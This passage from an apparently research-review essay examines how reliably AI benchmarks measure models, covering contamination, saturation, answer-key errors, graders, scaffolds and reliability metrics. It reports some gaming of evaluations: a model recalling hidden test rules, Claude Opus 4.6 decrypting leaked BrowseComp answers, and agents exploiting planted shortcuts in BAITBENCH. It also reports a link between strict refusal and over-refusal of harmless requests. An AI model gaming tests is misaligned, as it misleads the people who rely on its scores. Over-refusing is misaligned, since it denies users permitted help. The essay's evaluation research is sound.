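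Desai and colleagues adapted two ideas from the social sciences. A test has convergent validity if its results correlate strongly with those of an established test of the same concept, and discriminant validity if they correlate less strongly with those of tests of other concepts. For example, scores on a new anxiety questionnaire should correlate more strongly with scores on an accepted anxiety questionnaire than with scores on a vocabulary test. Researchers have validated few if any AI benchmarks well enough to serve as the established test, so Desai and colleagues compared groups of benchmarks instead. They checked whether results on benchmarks with the same label correlate more strongly with one another than with results on other benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that nearly half of benchmark articles present no evidence of construct validity, and comparisons like this are one way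 to provide it.

Before making the comparison, Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they considered unreliable. Four of them (BoolQ, IMDB, CIVICS and the stereotype part of DecodingTrust) were saturated, which they defined as a gap between the best and the median model of less than 5% of the possible score range. The other four (WikiFact, Dyck, bAbI and the abstract version of Synthetic Reasoning) require free-text answers that exactly match a key, and their ranking of three models differed from the one published by HELM, an earlier large evaluation project.

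These four failures came largely from the evaluation protocol. HELM gave models worked examples showing the expected format, while Desai and colleagues gave only written instructions. On bAbI, they told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items require a route such as "west north", and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong. Comparing the order of only three models with HELM's is a crude check, since a random order would match one time in six, but it revealed a real fault in the protocol.

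Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, those with the same capability label had the same average correlation, to two decimal places, as those with different labels. This comparison excludes summarisation, which differed from the other capabilities. A reasoning benchmark therefore ranked the models in about the same order as a knowledge benchmark did. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same safety label was 0.29 lower than between benchmarks with the same capability label. Some correlations within refusal, safety detection and bias were close to zero or negative.

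The method can detect a clear difference between types of benchmark. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model wrongly rejects harmless requests, and are designed to catch what refusal benchmarks miss. The average correlation between over-refusal and refusal benchmarks was −0.42, so models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to reject more harmless ones.

### Evidence from individual items

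Overall rankings can hide differences in which items models get right, so Desai and colleagues also studied individual items in the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. They used the ability-minus-difficulty equation from item response theory. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one version with a single ability per model and another with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted the 20% of answers they had held out.

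They measured prediction with AUC, the chance that the equation gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities barely improve the AUC, one ability is enough to describe both benchmarks.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
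| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Same capability label, all concepts | 0.012 |
| Same safety label, all concepts | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating two benchmarks as measuring separate abilities helped slightly more when both tested reasoning than when one tested reasoning and the other tested knowledge. The item results therefore also suggest that there is no clear boundary between "reasoning" and "knowledge". These results depend on the assumption that each benchmark measures one main ability, which Desai and colleagues accept is probably false for some benchmarks.

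Reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks come in more than one scoring format, and among them a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared concept label did. In a regression on pairs of these benchmarks, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). When the regression distinguished only between grading by a language model and all other grading, sharing a concept no longer had a positive effect. Changing the default judge model hardly altered this result. The finding is still a correlation, because most refusal benchmarks need free-text answers and a judge, so format and concept overlap.

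Desai and colleagues also examined the social-bias benchmark BBQ. Some of its questions describe two people and ask which one has some trait, when the text gives no way to tell. A model may choose a person because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. The correlation of BBQ accuracy rankings with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks. This matters because companies often report no bias result other than BBQ accuracy when they release a model.

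### The effect of general capability

A serious confound in these comparisons is that stronger models tend to do better on almost everything. The open models in the study by Desai and colleagues range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Across such a wide range, a history test and an algebra test would rank models similarly even if they required quite different skills.

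A simple model shows the size of the problem. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of general ability, skill at the labelled concept and everything else. These three parts are independent and have variances G, S and E across the models tested. The expected correlations are then:

same label: (G + S) / (G + S + E)

different labels: G / (G + S + E)

If the models differ greatly in general ability, so that G is 8 while S and E are both 1, the correlations are 0.90 and 0.80, and the labels seem to matter little. If the same benchmarks are used on models of similar general ability, so that G is 1, the correlations are 0.67 and 0.33, and the labels seem to matter much more.

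Statistically removing general ability would leave correlations of 0.50 and 0 in both cases. Desai and colleagues did not do this and list this as a limitation. They suggest subtracting the strongest pattern common to all the benchmarks before comparing the labels. They did split the models into those released before and after October 2024, and the capability labels made no difference in either group, but each group still mixes small and large models.

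The confound also weakens the conclusion about BBQ. Reasoning scores probably reflect general ability more than most bias scores do, so BBQ accuracy might correlate with reasoning scores only because both depend on general ability. That dependence would still be a problem for a bias benchmark, but it would not show that BBQ measures reasoning in particular.

Low correlations are ambiguous for another reason. If two scores have independent random errors, then

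observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably nine agent benchmarks ranked models, and found reliabilities from 0.148 to 0.841. The benchmarks at the two ends of that range would correlate at only about 0.35 even if they measured the same ability. A low correlation between two benchmarks can result from noisy scores, a fault in one of them, or different but reasonable definitions of a broad word such as "bias". To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to run the benchmarks repeatedly and examine the test items.

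A high correlation between two benchmarks shows that one's ranking predicts the other's for models like those tested. It doesn't show that either benchmark is valid, because both may use the same scoring format or contain the same flawed items. Nor does it show whether the scores are too high. If contamination added 15 points to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same, but a company that required a score of at least 80% could approve a model that would have scored lower without contamination.

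### Properties that go with saturation

Another approach treats each benchmark as one data point and looks for properties that go with a particular outcome. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks, using 14 properties that a team of 23 researchers had recorded. Their measure compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the standard error of that gap:

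R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7). A benchmark can have a high index even if no model scores near the maximum. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation rather than saturation if they could reliably distinguish the two.

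| Property | Groups compared | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Under two years and over five years | 43% and 55% saturated | The trend is not statistically significant |
| Number of items | All 60 | Larger benchmarks are less saturated | The index includes the number of items |
| Access to test data | 56 public, 4 private | No clear difference | Very few private benchmarks |
| Authorship | Experts and crowd workers | Expert benchmarks are less saturated at similar ages | Crowdsourced benchmarks are older |
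| Answer format | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No clear difference | Format may go with difficulty |
| Templates | 14 with, 46 without | No significant difference (p = 0.10) | Few templated benchmarks |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only benchmarks are more often saturated | They are 16 months older on average |
| Known quality problems | 40 with, 20 without | Benchmarks with problems are more saturated | They are 21 months older and have had more scrutiny |

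The effect of size is partly built into the calculation. MATH-500 has 500 items, and its best and fifth-best models scored 99.2% and 98.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. If the benchmark had 50,000 items and the same scores, the index would be 0.42. This is partly reasonable, because a one-point gap is easier to trust when there are more items. But a regression that predicts the index from the number of items is bound to show some relationship, so it is weak evidence about whether models take longer to master large benchmarks.

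In calculating the standard error, Akhtar and colleagues also make the unusual choice of replacing the number of items with its square root, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. MATH-500 therefore counts as having about 22 items. With all 500, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.14, or from "very high" to "low". When full item counts are used, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of five saturation bands, although their order remains similar. The share of benchmarks that are saturated is therefore much less certain than their ranking by saturation.

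Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding test data does not prevent saturation, but four private benchmarks are too few to establish this. Four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time, so even finding no saturation among the private ones could have been due to chance. Private data might delay saturation considerably without the effect showing up in this study. Private tests also guard against contamination, which researchers can study more directly by changing a model's training data.

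The evidence for expert authorship is somewhat better, because expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. But experts tend to write harder questions, and difficulty alone could explain the result. A research team could separate the effects of authorship and difficulty by asking experts and crowd workers to write items of equal difficulty, then tracking saturation in both sets for several years.

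### Signal and noise

Saturation matters to people comparing the best models. Developers who are still training a model often test ideas on small models and hope that the results will hold for a large one. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studied which benchmarks are useful for such tests, using 30 benchmarks and 375 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. It measures how reliable a benchmark is for a specific decision.

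The study defines signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of similar-sized models, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score varies between checkpoints, which are copies saved near the end of training, again divided by the average. For example, signal and noise are both low on the common-sense test HellaSwag and both high on the science test ARC Challenge.

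Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 different datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether small models and one-billion-parameter models agreed on which dataset was better. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs on which the models agreed. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone had little relationship with it. In a separate test, they used small models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores, and the prediction errors tended to be larger on noisier benchmarks (a correlation of 0.65).

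More items did not always help. A selection of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the full exam and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. This is compatible with the rule that a larger sample gives a smaller standard error, because that rule applies when the extra items come from the same population, and the researchers had removed the subjects that separated models worst. The drawback is narrower coverage, since a developer who uses only those 16 subjects learns nothing about the other 41.

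Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may also be a sign of poor items. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of items had errors, ten were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. We would expect about seven by chance, so this is weak evidence. Subjects with low ratios may be worth inspecting, but a high ratio doesn't show that the answer key is right.

Changing the scoring rule had a larger effect. The researchers measured how much probability a model gave to the text of the correct answer, a metric called bits per byte, instead of checking whether the model's answer was correct. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva MATH, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.9 to 88.6 and decision accuracy from 51%, about chance, to 90%. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, but predictions of the large model's score became much worse on a few, including the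 reading test SQuAD.

Because the items and models stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of scoring far better than a comparison between different benchmarks could. The new metric, bits per byte, also measures something different, since a small model can give a correct answer more probability than other models do and still never produce it. This makes the metric useful for choosing training data, but a customer who needs correct answers still has to know how often the finished model gives them.

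## Experiments that change one feature of a benchmark

Comparisons between benchmarks rarely reveal which feature caused a difference in results. An experiment can isolate the cause by running the same models on two versions of one benchmark that differ in a single feature. It produces two quantities:

shift for a model = score on the changed version − score on the original

change in a gap = shift for model A − shift for model B

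Two models can swap places in the ranking only if the gap between their scores changes. For example, if their scores are close and the new version lowers one by two points and the other by five, their order may change.

A shift in score also has to be larger than the variation between identical runs to count as an effect of the changed feature. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they used. So an experiment that runs each version once can produce a shift of a few points by chance.

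### Fresh copies of a familiar test

To test for contamination, researchers write new items that resemble a benchmark's existing ones and compare models' scores on the two sets. For GSM1k (2024), for example, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new arithmetic word problems to match those in GSM8K. A model that has memorised GSM8K instead of learning to solve such problems should do worse on the new set. Several families of models did, but most of the leading models of the time scored about the same on both.

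This method depends on the new items being as hard as the old ones. If they are harder, every model will score lower, whether or not it was trained on the originals. The best control is a model whose training ended before the originals were published. The effect of contamination is then the drop in the exposed model's score minus the drop in the control's.

Newer experiments apply the idea to coding agents. DeepSWE is a set of 113 original programming tasks from 91 code repositories. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, reports that DeepSWE's graders were written by hand to accept any implementation of the requested behaviour. Another benchmark, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score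 fell from 75.8% on the unmodified tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

These large drops could mean that the models had learned the original tasks too well or that the changes made the tasks harder. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it included no model known not to have seen the original tasks. Sampling error is also considerable with 89 tasks. The 95% margin of error on each drop could be as large as 12 or 13 points, although pairing each task with its modified version would probably reduce it.

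Another of their results is harder to explain by task difficulty. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents command-line tasks and grades them with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't give the vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. An automatic judge found that the model mentioned apparent hidden rules during normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

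A model could guess some of these rules, just as a musician would know roughly how high a soprano sings. But in the earlier study that Qin and colleagues were repeating, Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept applying the old rule. If it had been guessing, its answer should have changed with the instructions. This result also bears on system reliability, because an agent that follows a remembered rule over its actual instructions is not performing as required.

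### Models that recite the test

Contamination can start earlier, in the base model, before a developer trains it to act as an assistant. Qin and colleagues gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some of the models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the HumanEval problems with their reference solutions and copied a misspelling in one of them.

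The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for any item the model had recited.

| Base model | Original average | Average without credit for recited items |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE moved from first to last. However, the second average is a very cautious estimate, because a model that can recite an item might also have been able to solve it. For example, ERNIE recited 80.1% of GSM8K, and its score there fell from 91.21 to 17.21. The remaining points all came from the 19.9% of questions it hadn't recited, so it answered about 86% of those correctly. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it answered about 97% of the unrecited questions correctly.

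Either ERNIE had memorised those questions too and the procedure missed it, or it could solve most of them without having seen them. In the second case, its score on new GSM8K-style questions would be much closer to 91 than to 17. The recitation is convincing evidence that ERNIE's training data included the test items, but measuring how much this raised its score would require new questions.

### What detection methods miss

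A model can learn from a test item without reciting it, so Qin and colleagues warn that finding no matches does not prove the training data contained no test items. Matches can also be misleading. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can work out the other. All four base models matched 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, including the two with almost no matches on most other benchmarks.

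Searching the training data would be more direct, but *Test of Time* (2025) points out that most developers of leading models do not release it. Researchers can search public collections of web text instead. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found heavy contamination of MMLU in such text, while HumanEval and GSM8K were relatively clean. ERNIE still reproduced most of both. A developer's training data can include material that is missing from a public crawl, and the newest crawl in the search was from January 2025. A clean result for public web text is therefore weak evidence that a particular model was not trained on the benchmark.

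Exact searches also miss text that has the same content in different words. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, discussions, partial solutions and synthetic data can remain after a developer has removed the original questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test items, which the usual filters missed, raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level on the test.

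Rewriting benchmark questions lets researchers check whether a model saw the originals in training without access to the training data. *Test of Time* notes that such studies have consistently found lower scores on the rewritten versions. But a model may score lower because it is sensitive to wording in general, even if it never saw the originals.

Researchers can also compare a model's accuracy on questions written before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. The model can't have copied answers to the later questions from its training data, though familiar patterns may still help it. Subject matter and difficulty may also change over time, so a drop in accuracy at the cutoff is more convincing evidence of copying if models with different cutoffs each become less accurate at their own cutoff.

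### NIST's blind-data programme

Testing models on unreleased data should prevent much of this. NIST launched a programme that does so, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), organisations submit an original dataset that others cannot access, along with a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them all with the same data and metrics in an isolated environment. It plans to publish each model's scores with a measure of uncertainty.

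The programme is still small. It started with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, and had results for only one model. NIST plans four phases of growth and eventually wants hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas.

Withholding data prevents one of the five kinds of contamination that Angulo and colleagues distinguish.

| Kind | How the answer reaches the model | Does withholding the items prevent it? |
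|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data contain the items, possibly reworded | Yes |
| Derivative | The training data contain the documents behind the items | No |
| Temporal | The training data reveal an outcome the model is supposed to predict | No |
| Distributional | The training data contain many items with the same pattern | No |
| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test | Only if the answer is also out of its reach |

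One example of derivative contamination is a private genomics benchmark based on published case reports. A model can recall the reports even though the questions are secret. AITE reduces this risk by requiring original data, although an original dataset may still reflect discoveries published elsewhere.

The five categories are less clear in practice than in theory. Two outside coders used the researchers' scheme to record what evaluation documents disclose about contamination and related matters, and their median kappa across the questions was only 0.21. They disagreed mainly about when a question applied. This makes any count of how common each category is less reliable, but it doesn't affect the argument that secrecy doesn't remove published source documents.

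The last problem in the table arises when agents have internet access. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, had leaked into papers, blog posts and code discussions, where a model could find them during the test. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Reviewing the agent's transcript can catch this, but checking the training data would not.

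Secrecy also harms benchmark reliability, because outsiders who can't inspect the withheld items are less likely to find a wrong answer or a faulty grader. They have to trust the organisation that holds the data, and that organisation may also need access to a developer's unreleased model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in tests of this kind.

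NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on AITE's small number of tasks should not be expected to resemble results on new data and tasks. The programme is therefore better at keeping scores on its own tests meaningful than at showing that they apply elsewhere.

### Correcting the answer key

Wrong answers in a benchmark's key do the most harm when models are nearly perfect. Suppose a model answers 99% of the questions correctly and 5% of the key's answers are wrong. The grader will record failures on about 6% of the questions, but roughly five in six of those will be errors in the key, which makes the model's real failures hard to study.

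In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Joshua Vendrow and colleagues revised 15 popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions, and called the results "platinum benchmarks". Leading models still failed some simple problems, including elementary arithmetic word problems. These revisions removed false failures and exposed genuine ones that developers could previously have dismissed as noise in the benchmark.

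The study is unusual in linking benchmark construction to system reliability. An error rate of one in a hundred matters little when ranking models, but it is serious for a system that handles thousands of requests a day. A benchmark can't measure that rate if its answer key is wrong more often than the model.

Correcting a benchmark's errors can change how models rank on it. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes MMLU-Redux, for which researchers inspected 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, but found errors in 57% of the virology sample. When they scored models only on the questions without errors, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology, and Qwen2 72B fell from first to eighth in college chemistry.

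Part of this change in rankings may be due to the small sample. Only 43 virology questions remain after 57% are removed, so the standard error for a model with a true score of 80% would be about 6 points. Rankings of similar models could change considerably even if someone removed 57 questions at random. Comparing the corrected ranking with rankings from many random removals would show how much of the change came from the errors. Even without this test, the corrected virology score is better evidence of knowledge, because models no longer lose points for right answers.

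In coding benchmarks, the equivalent of a wrong answer key is often a faulty test, and faulty tests can be much more common than errors in MMLU. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified.

Corrections also make old and new scores hard to compare. The Terminal-Bench maintainers now use version numbers to show what an evaluator must do after a change. A new first number means rerunning the models, a new second number means only regrading their saved work, and a new third number means the old results remain valid. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks, removed 8 and reset the resource limits, so a change in a model's score since version 3.0 can't be attributed to the corrections alone.

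### Answer formats and graders

Multiple-choice questions let a model earn points by guessing. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random among c options on the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k) / c

A model that correctly answers 60% of questions without seeing any options, and guesses at random on the rest, would score 70% with four options and 64% with ten. Real models can also rule out unlikely options, so the difference may be larger.

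MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from four to ten, but it also filtered out easy questions and added harder ones from other sources, as Wolfe describes. Models score lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, and any of these changes could be responsible, so the comparison is a poor test of how the number of options affects scores.

A cleaner comparison keeps the questions and removes the answer options, as Nikhil Chandak and colleagues did with MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). Each tested model wrote its own answer, and a second model decided whether it matched the reference answer. The second model agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with each other, while multiple-choice results agreed poorly with the human grades. Several models changed rank when answer matching replaced multiple choice.

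This result depended on the grader having a reference answer. When a model had to judge the answers without one, it also agreed poorly with people. Describing a benchmark as "graded by a language model" is therefore too vague, because how well such a grader works can depend on whether it has a reference answer.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) compares two model graders on a harder judgement, whether an agent exploited a shortcut planted in a machine-learning task. On one family of tasks, one grader flagged 11.7% of the runs and the other flagged 21.0%, with a kappa of 0.52. Changing the grader could therefore almost halve an agent's measured rate of misbehaviour on those tasks.

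BAITBENCH's graders can be checked against held-out data where the shortcut doesn't work, because an agent that exploits the shortcut should do worse there. On tasks scored by accuracy, runs that the grader had flagged lost a median of 25 percentage points on the held-out data, compared with half a point for the other runs. The flags are therefore informative, although this doesn't show that every flag was correct.

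In both studies, the choice of format and grader affects the benchmark's reliability. Using a model grader can also make scores less reliable if it grades the same answer differently each time.

### Machine resources

Agents run programs, install software and test their own work, so their scores depend on the machine they use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) changed only the resources available to agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Agents scored 6 percentage points higher with the most generous configuration than with the strictest, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01).

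Some of the gain came from runs that no longer crashed. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs under the strict limits to 0.5% with no limits, according to a condensed copy of the post. But even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, the score would have risen by only 5.3 points. Some of those runs would surely have failed for other reasons, so the extra memory probably also let agents use methods that exceeded the strict limits.

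Random crashes add noise and make scores less reliable, while a limit that rules out certain methods changes the task itself. Neither setting is necessarily wrong, since a company with small machines may want to know how an agent performs on them.

The Terminal-Bench maintainers used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, and leading models rarely reach it. This makes the comparison fairer but the score less informative about efficiency. In the leaderboard runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, a difference that affects the cost to users.

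### The software around the model

Experiments on scaffolds have produced much less consistent results. At one extreme, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences of up to nearly 48 points for one model on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

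At the other extreme, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) ran two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. With only 50 tasks, however, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 5 points. Token use varied far more than the success rate, and one scaffold used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

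*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a larger, preregistered experiment with five models, three scaffolds and 139 questions, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold let the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a complete plan before acting. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by 28 points.

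The 28-point difference leaves out runs affected by a software bug, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold, which did worst with Opus on these questions, also had a different web tool from the other two, so some of the difference may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work.

Starace's measure also tends to exaggerate small effects. He subtracted the lowest of three scores from the highest, so even three equally good scaffolds would show a positive difference because of random variation. The differences of 4 and 6 points for GPT-5.5 could be largely noise, but noise is unlikely to explain most of the difference for Opus.

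On the harder questions, Opus gained more from a structured scaffold than the smaller Claude models did, although he had predicted that the most capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. An evaluator therefore can't assume that this dependence will disappear as models improve.

Small samples explain some of the other disagreement. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate on τ-bench by up to 27 percentage points. But each score came from one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so a 27-point shift is a difference of four tasks, and repeating a run could change the result by two tasks. The paper reports the figure as an estimate and does not test it for significance.

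The effect of scaffolds on rankings matters more to someone choosing a model than their effect on scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds that changing the scaffold changes models' scores but roughly preserves their order. It argues that developers can rarely design a scaffold good enough to lift a weak model above a much stronger one. Hardy and colleagues found that whether the order is preserved depends on the benchmark. Their measure of how similar model rankings are across scaffolds was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

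These findings are compatible because weak and strong models will keep roughly the same order under most scaffolds, while the order of the few best models can change.

Whether the scaffold's effect on a score is a fault depends on what the score is for. If a company will deploy the same model and scaffold that the evaluator tested, that effect belongs in the score. The scaffold also affects how the system fails. Golev found that each scaffold had its own typical failures, such as idle loops or running out of turns, and that these were similar for both models. Comparing results only by model name would hide this evidence about system reliability.

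### Effects and the gaps between leading models

The scores of leading models often differ by less than these effects. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares nine models on DeepSWE, and the top four score between 73.9% and 75.2%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, eight models score between 84.3% and 90.2%. This 5.9-point range is about as large as the shift Anthropic produced on version 2.0 by changing only the machine resources.

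The effect on rankings, however, depends on how much an experiment changes the gap between two models' scores, relative to the size of that gap. This can be calculated directly for three of the experiments.

| Feature changed | Shift for each model (points) | Change in the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements or starting code of DeepSWE tasks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash −13.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro −15.8 | 2.5 |
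| Credit for recited items | Hy3-preview −1.3, ERNIE-5.5-Flash −16.6 | 15.3 |
| Scaffold in BAITBENCH | GPT-5.4 +4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 −4.2 | 8.9 |

Both models scored much lower on the modified DeepSWE tasks, but the gap between them changed by only 2.5 points, and Kimi stayed ahead. A 2.5-point change would still be enough to reorder the top four models in the Sage comparison. BAITBENCH measures how often agents exploit shortcuts. Neither model's shift on it was statistically significant, but the shifts were in opposite directions, so the estimated gap between the models changed by almost 9 points. That change is even more uncertain than either shift alone.

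Contamination has the clearest potential to change a ranking, because developers train on different data and it rarely affects all models equally. Wrong answer keys and scoring formats can also favour particular models. All three mainly threaten benchmark reliability, since rerunning the benchmark will usually give the same misleading score. Resource limits and scaffolds affect score reliability when they differ between evaluations that people treat as identical.

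Most of these experiments measure average success, so they provide little evidence about system reliability.

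## Experiments that repeat and disturb the same test

A buyer can't tell from an average score whether an agent would repeat a success on the same task or cope with the same request in different words. To test both, Rabanser and colleagues ran agents several times on identical tasks, then reworded the requests. They also changed the data formats and made tools fail. Their results are mainly evidence about system reliability, but the study also shows how a faulty benchmark can distort the measurement.

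### Fifteen agents on two benchmarks

The February 2026 preprint covered 14 agents. The final version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, dropped five of them and added six, for a total of 15. These 15 use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026).

The agents worked on 165 GAIA tasks, which require steps such as searching the web, reading files or running code to find a short answer. They also worked on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors. Each benchmark had a single scaffold.

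In the basic condition, an agent attempts each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where the model allows it, so any remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding in parallel computation. To test rephrasing, they have GPT-4o write five new versions of each request in the style of a real user, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. To test changes in the environment, they rename data fields, alter date and time formats and restructure the tools' responses. In the fault test, they simulate timeouts, server errors and other failures on 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checks the transcript for broken rules.

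Neither benchmark keeps conditions perfectly constant. GAIA agents use the live web, which can change between runs, and τ-bench agents talk to a simulated customer. Some of the variation the study attributes to an agent may therefore come from the web or the simulated customer.

### Twelve metrics in four groups

Rabanser and colleagues took their four groups of metrics from safety engineering, after finding the same concerns in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control. All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column shows the range of scores across the 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages each agent's scores on the two benchmarks.

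| Group | Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all pass or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | Whether successful runs use each kind of action equally often | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Whether successful runs take the same steps in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are | 0.68–0.81 |
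| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, divided by normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with altered formats, divided by normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with rephrased requests, divided by normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
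| | Brier score | How close each confidence rating is to the result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rules | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that passed. A task run five times scores 1 if all the runs pass or all fail, and 0.04 if three pass.

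For calibration, the researchers sort the N results into ten bands by stated confidence. If band b contains n_b results, then

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in band b − average confidence in band b|

The Brier score compares each confidence rating c with the result y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on each of ten tasks and completes six. Its calibration is 0.70, because its confidence is 30 points too high. Its Brier score is 0.67. Its discrimination is 0.5, the same as chance, because it reported the same confidence on the tasks it failed as on those it completed.

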